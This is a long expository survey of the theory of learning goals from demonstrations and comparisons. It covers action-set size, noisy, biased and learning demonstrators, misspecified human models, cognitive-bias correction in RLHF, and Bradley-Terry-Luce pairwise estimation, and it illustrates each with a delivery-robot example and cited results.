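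## How the number of available actions affects the number of demonstrations

Suppose the delivery robot could choose among 4,000 moves in each state instead of 4. Each move its owner made could then carry up to 12 bits of information about her goal instead of 2, so the counting bound would fall to about a sixth. But the number of possible rules the robot might have to learn would also rise, from 4¹⁰⁰ to 4,000¹⁰⁰. Foster and colleagues' formula depends on the logarithm of that number, so its result would rise from about 2,800 demonstrations to about 16,600.

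If the owner always makes the same move in the same state, the estimate of how many demonstrations are needed rises with the number of available moves only because of the method of proof. The proof works for any set of candidate rules, so its estimate depends on how many rules there are, and more moves mean more rules. A robot that copies its owner state by state learns her move in a state from seeing it once, whether she had 4 options or 4,000. It can make mistakes only in states missing from the recordings, and after N demonstrations each state adds at most about 0.37/N to the chance of a mistake in a run. With 100 states and at most 20 points to lose, about 740 demonstrations bring the average shortfall down to 1 point, however many moves there are.

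### Demonstrators who choose at random

If the owner varies her moves in the same state, a single observation no longer reveals her rule. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that even in a task with a single state, the error in the estimated probabilities of her moves shrinks no faster than √(A/N), where A is the number of available moves and N is the number of observations. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 400 observations with 4 moves and 400,000 with 4,000. An analysis that bounds this error and then converts it into lost reward therefore makes it look as if large action sets require very many demonstrations.

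The robot doesn't need good estimates of these probabilities to earn as much as its owner on average. Suppose that in each state, it copies a move picked at random from those she recorded in that state at the same step. Averaged over all the recordings she might have made, this move has exactly the same distribution as a fresh choice by her, even if she recorded only one move there. The robot draws from the moves for each state and step at most once per run, so it doesn't matter on average that they are a poor sample of her habits.

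The owner's earlier recorded moves affect which later piles contain any cards, which complicates the analysis. Rajaraman and colleagues handle this with a coupling, which generates the robot's run and the owner's run from shared random draws. Under the coupling, the robot loses nothing on average unless it reaches an empty pile, which happens with probability at most of order S·H·log(N)/N. Multiplying this probability by the H points at stake gives their bound, which doesn't depend on A.

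A robot that has to predict its owner's moves must still estimate their probabilities, at a cost that grows with A.

### Questions with many correct answers

Copying the demonstrator's action in each state also requires states to recur, but a program that answers mathematics questions rarely sees the same question twice. Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, so if answers are 100 words long and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible actions.

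They assume that the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a finite list of candidate rules, but let the demonstrator choose among correct answers however she likes. If she is always correct, this assumption is weaker than assuming that her policy belongs to a finite list. Any finite list of policies gives a list of rules that is at most as long, since each policy defines a rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. But a finite list of rules can allow infinitely many policies, since there are infinitely many ways to choose between even two correct answers.

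Maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable, can fail under this assumption. Suppose a robot can either leave a parcel at an office door or hand it over in person. A strict rule allows only handing it over, while a lenient rule allows both. The owner is strict, so every recording shows her handing a parcel over, which fits both rules. Maximum likelihood doesn't favor handing parcels over in offices that aren't in the recordings, because a policy that hands them over in the recorded offices and leaves them at the door everywhere else fits the recordings equally well. If nearly every office is new, the robot may be wrong nearly every time, however many recordings it has.

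One fix is to assume that the demonstrator chooses evenly among all correct answers, so that the recordings favour the strict rule, but this fails if she has habits. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one she always gives. Each recording has a probability of 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true one, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule. If the robot then answers at random from that rule's list, it is right 1% of the time. More recordings only widen the gap in likelihood. The robot could repeat her recorded answer to this question, but that wouldn't help with a new one.

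Joshi and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for the repaired method. With enough examples, it gives a correct answer to most questions with probability at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest number of correct answers that any candidate rule allows, so the guarantee is almost useless when a question has millions of correct answers.

### Voting among the candidate rules

In the parcel example, both rules allow handing the parcel over in person, so the robot can serve its owner without learning whether she is strict or lenient. This suggests a voting method, in which the robot keeps every candidate rule that fits the recordings so far and picks the answer that most of them allow. If all the remaining candidates allow some answer, the robot chooses it and is right. Otherwise, the owner's next demonstration eliminates at least one candidate. The number of mistakes is therefore at most one less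 than the number of candidates.

That limit grows linearly with the number of candidates, and a version of Joshi and colleagues' example shows that a majority vote can come close to it. The robot visits seven offices, once each. At each office, it must choose whether to hand over the parcel or leave it at the door before it sees what its owner does there. The owner wants every parcel handed over. The robot has 15 candidate rules. One is true, and the other 14 are false, with two for each office. Both false rules for an office require the parcel to be left at that office's door and allow either method elsewhere. They differ only about weekend deliveries, which don't come up.

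At the first office, 14 candidates accept leaving the parcel at the door and 13 accept handing it over, so the robot leaves it at the door. The owner then hands one over, which eliminates two candidates. The same thing happens at every office, so the robot makes seven mistakes. With 500 offices and 1,001 candidates, it would make 500 mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues' rule gives each candidate a weight, initially 1, and works as follows:

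1. The robot chooses the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
2. It eliminates every candidate that rejects the owner's answer.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the robot's own answer.

The robot does the doubling without knowing whether its answer was wrong. The table shows the support for leaving the parcel at the door and for handing it over.

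| Office | Majority vote (door : hand over) | Weighted vote (door : hand over) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 : 13 | 14 : 13 |
| 2 | 12 : 11 | 12 : 12 |
| 3 | 10 : 9 | 10 : 12 |
| 4 | 8 : 7 | 8 : 10 |
| 5 | 6 : 5 | 6 : 8 |
| 6 | 4 : 3 | 4 : 6 |
| 7 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 4 |

The weighted vote is wrong at the first office and, if the tie goes the wrong way, at the second. After the second office, the true rule has a weight of 4 and outweighs the two false rules at every later office. The robot would make at most two mistakes even with 500 offices.

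In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. The true rule is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with every mistake, but the total weight never increases. Doubling adds the weight of the candidates that accept only the owner's answer, and elimination removes at least the weight of those that accept only the robot's. Since the robot chose the answer accepted by the greatest weight of candidates, elimination removes at least as much as doubling adds. After k mistakes, the true rule's weight is 2ᵏ, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of candidates.

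To turn this into a guarantee for new questions, the agent goes through m recorded examples once, keeps the policy it had at each stage, and answers each new question with one of these policies picked at random. If the demonstrator is always correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's error rate is at most

(16·log₂ R + 12·log₂(2/δ)) / m,

where R is the number of candidates. For the delivery robot's 1.1 trillion possible goals, an error rate of 5% at 95% confidence takes about 14,000 examples. The number of possible answers has no effect. Joshi and colleagues note that a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire could be adapted to give a similar logarithmic guarantee, but the number of examples would grow as 1/ε² even for a perfect demonstrator, instead of 1/ε.

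If the agent may submit k answers and needs only one to be correct, a variant of the rule divides the base-2 logarithm by log₂(k + 1), so three attempts halve it. This is the best possible result up to constant factors, even though the agent still sees only one correct answer per training question.

The theorem limits the number of demonstrations but not the amount of computation. A direct implementation stores and updates a weight for every candidate, which is over a trillion weights for the robot and far more for a neural network. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to make the method practical for language models.

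### When the agent can't see the actions

An agent may see the states a demonstrator visits but not the actions taken. For example, a video of a car shows where it goes but not how the driver uses the pedals and wheel. If the agent can see the actions of a deterministic demonstrator, the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε, where ε is the allowed gap between its performance and the demonstrator's. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* gives a 1/ε² bound for agents that see only features of the states the demonstrator visits, and this bound holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic.

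The proof uses a task with two states, a good one and a bad one. The demonstrator acts optimally, but chance plays such a large part that she spends only slightly more than half her time in the good state. The agent has to infer which state she prefers from how often she is in each. With a 51% to 49% split, it needs about 6,800 independent observations to guess correctly 95% of the time, and with a 50.1% to 49.9% split it needs about 680,000. If the agent could see her actions, it could copy them without having to infer which state she prefers.

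In the paper's guarantee, the number of samples from the demonstrator doesn't depend on the number of available actions, A. Only the number of practice runs does, and it grows with log A. Even if unlimited recordings had shown the agent which state is good, it would still have to practise to find out which action leads there. In the worst case, the number of practice runs this takes also grows as 1/ε².

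### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take infinitely many values. An exact recording of one could in principle carry unlimited information, but an agent that must generalise to new states will almost never reproduce the demonstrator's angle exactly, so theorems based on how often the agent's and demonstrator's actions differ give no useful guarantee. Rounding the angles to a finite set doesn't necessarily help, because the rounding errors can grow as the agent acts.

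Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that look harmless. The system is deterministic, and the demonstrator's action is a smooth function of the state. The system is also stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the demonstrator's control and with no control at all. The agent doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise or ask questions. The theorem applies to agents with a "simple" policy, meaning that the average action varies smoothly with the current state and depends on nothing else, and that any random noise is the same in every state.

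In the states the demonstrator visits, n demonstrations allow the agent to match her actions to within an error of order n^(−s/k), where k is the number of dimensions of the function it has to learn and s measures how smooth that function is. When the agent acts for itself, its error in the worst case is at least of order

1.05ᴴ · n^(−s/k),

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply its policy can vary. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If s = k, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 therefore multiplies the minimum number of demonstrations for a given small error by about 130. The bound also covers methods that infer a reward function from the demonstrations, and even methods that know the reward, as long as they don't practise.

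The proof uses two possible environments that look the same in the demonstrations. The agent must learn a curved function from examples as part of the task, so it makes a small error and drifts sideways. The demonstrator never drifts, so the recordings don't show how to respond. Because the agent's policy is smooth, its response to a small drift is roughly a fixed multiple, a, of the drift. In one version of the construction, the drift is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in one environment and by a − 0.9 in the other. The drift dies away only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first environment and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the drift grow by 15% per step in either environment, or about 16-fold in 20 steps. Doing nothing at all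 would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. Copying her actions in the states she visits cancels the effect that made the system stable without control.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system isn't stable without control and its state has enough dimensions, exponential growth is unavoidable for every kind of policy.

They also simulated the difficult system from their proof. A neural network trained by ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further, and training made the drift worse even as the network's error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, did better. They improved further with action chunking, in which the agent commits to several actions before it looks at the state again. Chunking avoided exponential growth in the drift, which the researchers attribute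 to the system being stable when the agent doesn't react to the drift. Purely random actions ended up with less drift than any learned policy, but this doesn't mean they performed the task, because the comparison measures only drift.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows how a more complicated policy can help. Suppose the drift is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the agent doesn't know which. It can push by 1.1 times the drift in one direction, then by 1.1 times the new drift in the other. One of the pushes cancels the drift exactly. If the wrong one comes first, a drift of 1 cm grows to 2.2 cm and then disappears. This policy is more complicated because it depends on the time as well as the state. Choosing the direction at random each time also works in most runs, but the drift becomes enormous in the rare runs where the agent keeps guessing wrong.

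Better demonstrations can remove the need for such tricks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in every direction, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error. Once the cloned policy's error on her states is small enough, its error when acting is at most that error times a factor that grows linearly with H, plus a term for the states at the edge of the spread. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, as long as the demonstrator keeps it stable. One way to get such data is to add small random disturbances while she demonstrates, so that the recordings include drifts and her corrections.

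## How noise and error in the demonstrator change what can be learned

Suppose the delivery robot's owner chooses between the same two routes many times, and the robot has to work out which is better for her. If she never makes mistakes, one choice is enough. If she sometimes picks the worse route at random, the robot can go by the majority of her choices, and how many choices it needs depends on how often she picks the better route.

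Let p be the probability that she picks the better route each time, where p is above 50%. The majority misleads the robot only if she is wrong in at least half of n choices. Any one sequence with that many mistakes has a probability of at most (p(1 − p))^(n/2), and there are at most 2ⁿ such sequences. The chance of error is therefore at most

(2·√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ,

which is a form of the Chernoff bound. For 99% confidence, it requires 8 choices from an owner who is right 92% of the time and 226 from one who is right 60% of the time. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives 5 and roughly 130. Either way, noise makes this task slower.

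### Learning how much better one option is

A robot that has to weigh its owner's preference for a route against something else, such as wear on its motors, also needs to know how strong that preference is. An owner who never errs picks the better route every time, whether it is worth 1 point more to her or 10, so the robot can't learn the size of the difference by watching her repeat the choice. It would have to change the alternatives, as Amin and Singh's agent does when it picks new environments.

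An owner who errs reveals the gap through how often she errs. Under the logistic rule, if the better route is worth Δ points more and her rationality parameter is β, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

After n choices, the robot can estimate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small increase in Δ raises p by βp(1 − p) times as much. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the standard error of the gap:

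1 / (β·√(n·p(1 − p))).

The term β²p(1 − p) is the Fisher information of one choice. More information per choice means a smaller error, and no unbiased method can achieve a lower error than this formula gives.

For a given gap, raising β has two opposite effects. Her choices respond more sharply to the gap, but they also become more predictable, so each one carries less news. To get the standard error down to 10% of the gap, the robot needs

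n = 1 / (0.1² · (βΔ)² · p(1 − p))

choices. The number is smallest when βΔ is about 2.4, where she picks the better route about 92% of the time and the robot needs about 230 choices. If the routes are worth 12 and 11 points, this corresponds to β = 2.4.

| How often she picks the better route | Choices to learn which is better (Chernoff bound, 99%) | Choices to learn the gap to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
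| 60% | 226 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 33 | 440 |
| 92% | 8 | 230 |
| 99% | 3 | 480 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 2,100 |
| 100% | 1 | no number is enough |

The formula underestimates how many choices are needed near the bottom of the table. An owner who is right 99.9% of the time makes about two mistakes in 2,100 choices on average. About one time in eight she makes none, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Small errors in p also matter more at this end of the table. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the inferred gap by half, whereas the same increase of 0.9 percentage points near 50% hardly changes it. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, find the same instability for other kinds of randomised choice and advise against inferring the gap once the demonstrator has nearly settled on one option.

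The calculation assumes that the robot knows β. If it doesn't, more choices determine only the product βΔ, since a larger Δ with a smaller β gives the same choice probabilities. If β is the same for all her choices, the robot can still learn that one preference is twice as strong as another. To weigh her preference against an outside drawback, it needs to know β, which it could perhaps estimate from choices where it already knows Δ.

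Villin and colleagues calculate how much a wrong assumption about β reduces performance. On their measure, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Besides making random mistakes, people can choose badly because they are short-sighted or too optimistic about their chances. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how such biases affect what an agent can infer when it knows exactly which bias the demonstrator has. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward function against the truth.

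The first test used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible levels each, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated demonstrators had one of eight types of irrationality, at various strengths. The agent watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, then calculated the exact probability of every candidate. With 30 steps, the agent learned more from seven of the eight types, at one or more strengths, than from a perfectly rational demonstrator. The exception was a bias that made demonstrators feel losses more strongly than gains. Optimism gave the best results, followed by a distorted belief about chance, at a setting that made demonstrators underestimate their control over what happens, and then logistic noise.

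Many other bias strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each type of bias after seeing the results, which somewhat favours the biased demonstrators in the comparison.

A demonstrator's biases can help an agent identify her goals, because a rational person may act the same way whatever she wants. On an icy grid with holes, a rational demonstrator steps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, but an optimistic one risks falling in and heads for the larger reward. The same effect appeared in a driving simulator with four candidate reward functions, where identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions, so the agent gained less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she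 cared enough about speed, so the agent gained 1 bit.

They also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. In one family of problems with a single state and two actions, an agent can fully identify the reward function from a demonstrator who follows the logistic rule, but learns nothing from a perfectly rational one. The same action is best under every candidate reward function, so a perfectly rational demonstrator always chooses it, while a logistic demonstrator chooses it with a different probability under each candidate. This result assumes that the agent knows those probabilities exactly. An agent that has to estimate them from choices needs the amount of demonstration given in the table above.

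### When the agent has the wrong model

More demonstrations reduce the effect of random noise, but not of systematic error. Suppose a robot's owner takes the worse of two routes 60% of the time out of habit. If the robot assumes the owner makes only random mistakes, then after 226 choices it will be 99% confident that the worse route is the better one, and further choices will increase that confidence.

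In a second set of tests, Chan and colleagues had the agent assume logistic noise whatever the demonstrator's real bias was. Its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. This can happen because the prior gives each of the 64 candidates a probability of 1.6%, and a wrong model of the demonstrator can push the true candidate far below that. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator may head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The agent assumes she considered both and infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

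The agent's model did not have to be exact. An agent that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed the logistic rule. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount on the future and a fixed cut-off, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much damage a small error in the model of the demonstrator can do. Its first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any finite set of recordings and any model of the demonstrator, the proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the agent's squared error about her reward function is more than half the largest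 possible. The construction puts narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. These spikes barely change her overall behaviour, but they completely change how likely the recordings are under each reward function.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the angles that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition that rules out the spikes: the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward weights vary. Then

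expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · (error in the model of the person),

where the error in the model is the average divergence between her real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, in the states she visits. Halving the modelling error halves this limit. For a logistic choice between two options, c can't exceed β²p(1 − p), the Fisher information of the choice, so the guarantee is weak for people who are nearly always right. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task where the condition fails.

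They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the demonstrator, from which the agent had to infer the pad's position. The agent started with a model of a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The agent's error in locating the pad fell as its model improved, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred position. This test was easier than discovering an unknown bias, because the agent had to infer only one number and its model moved straight towards the correct one.

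The two studies are compatible, since Chan and colleagues' worst results came from large modelling errors. An agent can make an even larger error when it is wrong about which options a person had. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), in the most extreme case the agent mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what she wants.

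In a more recent study, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a new method on real people in larger tasks. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. Standard methods assume that people take the whole future into account, while the new method lets planning depth vary with the situation. On recordings held back from training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, up from 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, up from 62.9%. These results are evidence for a better model of how people plan, but not for a more accurate reward function. The two methods inferred rewards that were consistent with each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument implies that better prediction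 alone can't determine which part of the behaviour is the goal.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An agent may not need to model a demonstrator's errors in detail if it knows how large they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far she falls short of the best possible behaviour. The agent keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit.

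Suppose the robot's building has three junctions, each with two possible turns, one of which is better by 1 point. There are eight candidate goals, one for each combination of better turns. Three owners each take the better turn at two junctions and the worse turn at the other, and each errs at a different junction. Each owner therefore loses 1 point, which is their declared limit. Although every owner errs, the first owner's behaviour narrows the candidates to four, the second's to two, and the third's to the true goal.

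A majority vote at each junction would also have worked here. But if each owner knew the better turn at only one junction and had a limit of 2 points, the majority would be wrong at every junction. Intersecting the sets would then leave five of the eight candidates, including the one that matches the majority's wrong choice at every junction.

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about when the method succeeds. Both bound how far the truly best behaviour can fall short of optimal under any remaining reward function. If the bound is near zero, that behaviour is nearly optimal under all of them.

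- **Near-optimal demonstrators.** The first theorem allows the agent to combine the demonstrators in any proportions. The shortfall is at most the difference between the combination's behaviour and the best behaviour, plus the average declared limit. The difference is the total difference in the share of time spent on each state and action.
- **Sufficient coverage.** The second theorem doesn't need anyone close to optimal. It requires that for every reward function under which the best behaviour falls more than δ short, some demonstrator trails the best behaviour by more than her limit minus δ. Her own shortfall under that reward function is the sum of the two amounts, which exceeds her limit, so the agent discards it. The shortfall under the remaining reward functions is then at most δ.

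Another theorem guarantees that a new demonstrator will narrow the set if her declared limit is below the share of her time that she spends on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations that others have already covered. Rewards are scaled to add up to 1, so the average reward across the robot's 400 combinations is 0.0025. If earlier owners have covered 200 combinations and the new one spends 10% of her time on uncovered ones, the guarantee holds if her limit is below 0.0005, a fifth of that average. A demonstrator with a higher limit may still narrow the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. All three theorems assume that the agent knows exactly how each demonstrator divides her time, so they concern the number of demonstrators rather than the number of demonstrations.

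The result depends on the declared limits, which must not exclude the true reward function. In the three-junction example, if the first owner declared herself perfect and the robot had no other evidence, it would accept her wrong turn as her preference. If all three declared themselves perfect, no candidate would fit. Overstating the errors is safer but less informative. With limits of 2 points instead of 1, five candidates would remain. When nobody knows the true limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results on separate data. They list the lack of a more principled method as a limitation.

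Tests of the approach used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer short cuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 runs and had the same declared limit of 0.1. The comparison method, maximum entropy, fits one reward function to all the runs under the logistic rule. The table gives the shortfall of the behaviour that is best under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

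| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Intersecting sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Intersecting sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy does badly in the second version because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignore any given portal. The new method also had help from a rule for choosing among the reward functions left after the intersection. There are usually many, including one that rewards everything equally, so the agent picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a much worse baseline policy. The experiment doesn't separate this rule's effect from the intersection's.

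In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that require five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model gave the correct solution a higher score than a solution with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

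### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's skill can also change while the agent watches. An owner in a new building tries several routes and gradually settles on one. After that, her choices show only which route she thinks is best, but the agent can infer how bad the others were from how long she took to abandon them.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) estimate rewards from the choices of a demonstrator who is still learning which options are best. The agent sees which option she picks each time but not the reward she gets. One of their demonstrators tries all the options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls too far below the best average. The gap needed to drop an option shrinks as she tries it more often, and the agent knows this rule. So if she drops a delivery route after trying it 460 times in a series of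 10,000 deliveries, its average must have been about 0.4 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The error of this estimate falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times she tries the worse option. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor. A demonstrator who learns efficiently is harder to learn from, because the number of times she tries the worse option grows only logarithmically with the length of the series. The agent's error therefore shrinks extremely slowly.

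The result also depends on how she explores. If she tries routes at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best, she stops exploring at the same time whatever the gaps are, so the agent can't learn about the gaps from when she stops. If the agent knows the form of her rule but not its constants, it can learn the gaps only up to a common scale, much as when β is unknown. The demonstrators in these tests were algorithms, and it is unclear whether people follow any such rule closely enough for this to work.

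Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume less about how the demonstrator learns. In their first model, she may explore in any way, as long as her average loss per step approaches zero over time. An agent that always repeats her previous choice does nearly as well as she does. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most 1 point more than hers. But it can't learn the sizes of the rewards. If she picks the same option every time, all the options may be equally good, or only that one may be worth anything. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' result, because their agent knows the rule by which the demonstrator explores.

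In the second model, the demonstrator follows the logistic rule with a fixed β that the agent knows, and her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. She never stops making mistakes, so the frequencies of her choices reveal the sizes of the rewards, up to an added constant. If her average error falls as 1/√T over T steps, the agent's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on the agent's error is inversely proportional to the probability of her least likely choice, so it is weak when she hardly ever picks that option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the agent can also predict her choice probabilities efficiently.

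Petriconi and colleagues aim to recover what the learner currently believes about the gaps. Early on, an owner may avoid a good route because her first two trips on it went badly. Her choices then reflect her belief that the route is bad, and they can't reveal the true gap until she has discovered it herself.

### Biased raters

People who compare answers from language models have biases too, and these vary from question to question. In the Linda problem, a well-known example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

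If three out of four raters choose the biased answer, the best-fitting reward function under the logistic rule scores that answer higher at any positive β shared by all the comparisons, because β affects only the size of the difference. If each comparison has its own β, the correct answer scores higher when the β of the comparison favoring it is more than three times that of the comparisons favoring the biased answer.

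*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β using a language model judge, which estimates the probability that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias. The higher the estimate, the closer β is to zero. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high β.

They tested the method on a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on the resulting reward function gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 got only about 1.7% right. With five biased preferences for every correct one, the new method's score fell to 53.5%.

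The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the score was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the difference was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge's estimates were backwards, and reversed them if so. The method therefore needs far fewer correct labels than ordinary training, but someone must still decide which answers count as biased.

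## Learning goals from comparisons

A person who can't steer the delivery robot can still watch recordings of two trips and pick the better one. Theorems about such comparisons are stated in terms of the number of answers the person gives. Most of the theorems below assume passive collection, which means the pairs are chosen before the person answers any questions.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

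The standard model, Bradley-Terry-Luce, gives every item a score and applies the logistic rule to each pair, using the scores in place of total rewards. An item can be a trip, a product or a written answer.

The noise scale σ is the inverse of the rationality parameter β. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) traces the model to Bradley and Terry, who introduced it in 1952, and to Luce, who derived it from axioms about choice. McFadden later showed that the same probabilities arise if a person adds a random error from a particular distribution to each score and picks the option with the larger total. Only differences between scores affect the choices, so theorists usually require the scores to sum to zero.

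Researchers usually estimate the scores by maximum likelihood. The search has no false peaks to get stuck on, and at the best scores each item's expected number of wins equals its recorded number. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no method has a smaller worst-case error, apart from constant factors, if the pairs are well spread. With d items and n comparisons, the squared errors in the scores then add up to an amount of order

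σ² · d² / n.

The average squared error per item is of order σ²d/n, so twice as many items need twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

### Four items in a chain

Suppose four trips, A, B, C and D, are almost equally good, σ is 1, and the owner answers 60 questions. In a chain, she compares A with B, B with C and C with D, 20 times each. In a complete design, she compares all six pairs 10 times each. Comparing two of these trips m times gives an estimate of their difference with a variance of about 4/m.

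In the chain, each estimated difference between neighbours has a variance of 4/20 = 0.2. The robot can estimate the difference between A and D only by adding three of these, which gives a variance of 0.6. In the complete design, it has only 10 direct comparisons of A and D, but it can also compare them indirectly through B or C. Each indirect route combines two sets of 10 comparisons and is as informative as 5 direct ones. The total is equivalent to 20 direct comparisons, so the variance is 0.2, as it is for every other pair.

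| Pair | Typical error in a chain | Typical error in a complete design |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| A–C, B–D | 0.63 points | 0.45 points |
| A–D | 0.77 points | 0.45 points |

The chain does just as well on the pairs the owner compared and worse on all the others. It would take 180 comparisons to reduce the error for A and D to 0.45. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that every pattern connecting all the items has an error of order σ²d/n if the error counts only differences between compared items, weighted by how often the person compared them.

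The error in the scores themselves depends on which pairs are compared. Shah and colleagues record how often each pair appears in a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero if the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them, and small if the groups are only weakly linked. Their upper bound on the total squared error is proportional to σ²d/(λ₂n). For four items, λ₂ is 0.67 in the complete design and 0.20 in the chain, so the bound is 3.4 times as large for the chain. The total variance in the example differs by less, 0.5 for the chain against 0.3 for the complete design, because λ₂ reflects only the combination of scores that the comparisons measure least precisely.

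With d items, the worst-case error is at least of order d³/n for a chain, compared with d²/n for a complete design, so long chains do much worse. The same problem arises when there are many comparisons within each of two groups but only a single pair linking them, for example, if an owner compares trips within the east wing and trips within the west wing, but only one eastern trip with a western one. A star, where she compares one reference trip with each of the others, achieves the d²/n rate with only d − 1 different pairs.

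Shah and colleagues also tested five patterns on online workers, who judged the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. They recruited 140 workers for each task and assigned them to patterns at random. The errors were generally consistent with the theory, and were lowest for the complete design and highest for the chain.

### Sharing information through features

If the score is a weighted sum of features, a comparison of two trips also provides information about trips that share those features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of maximum likelihood with d features. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

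√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

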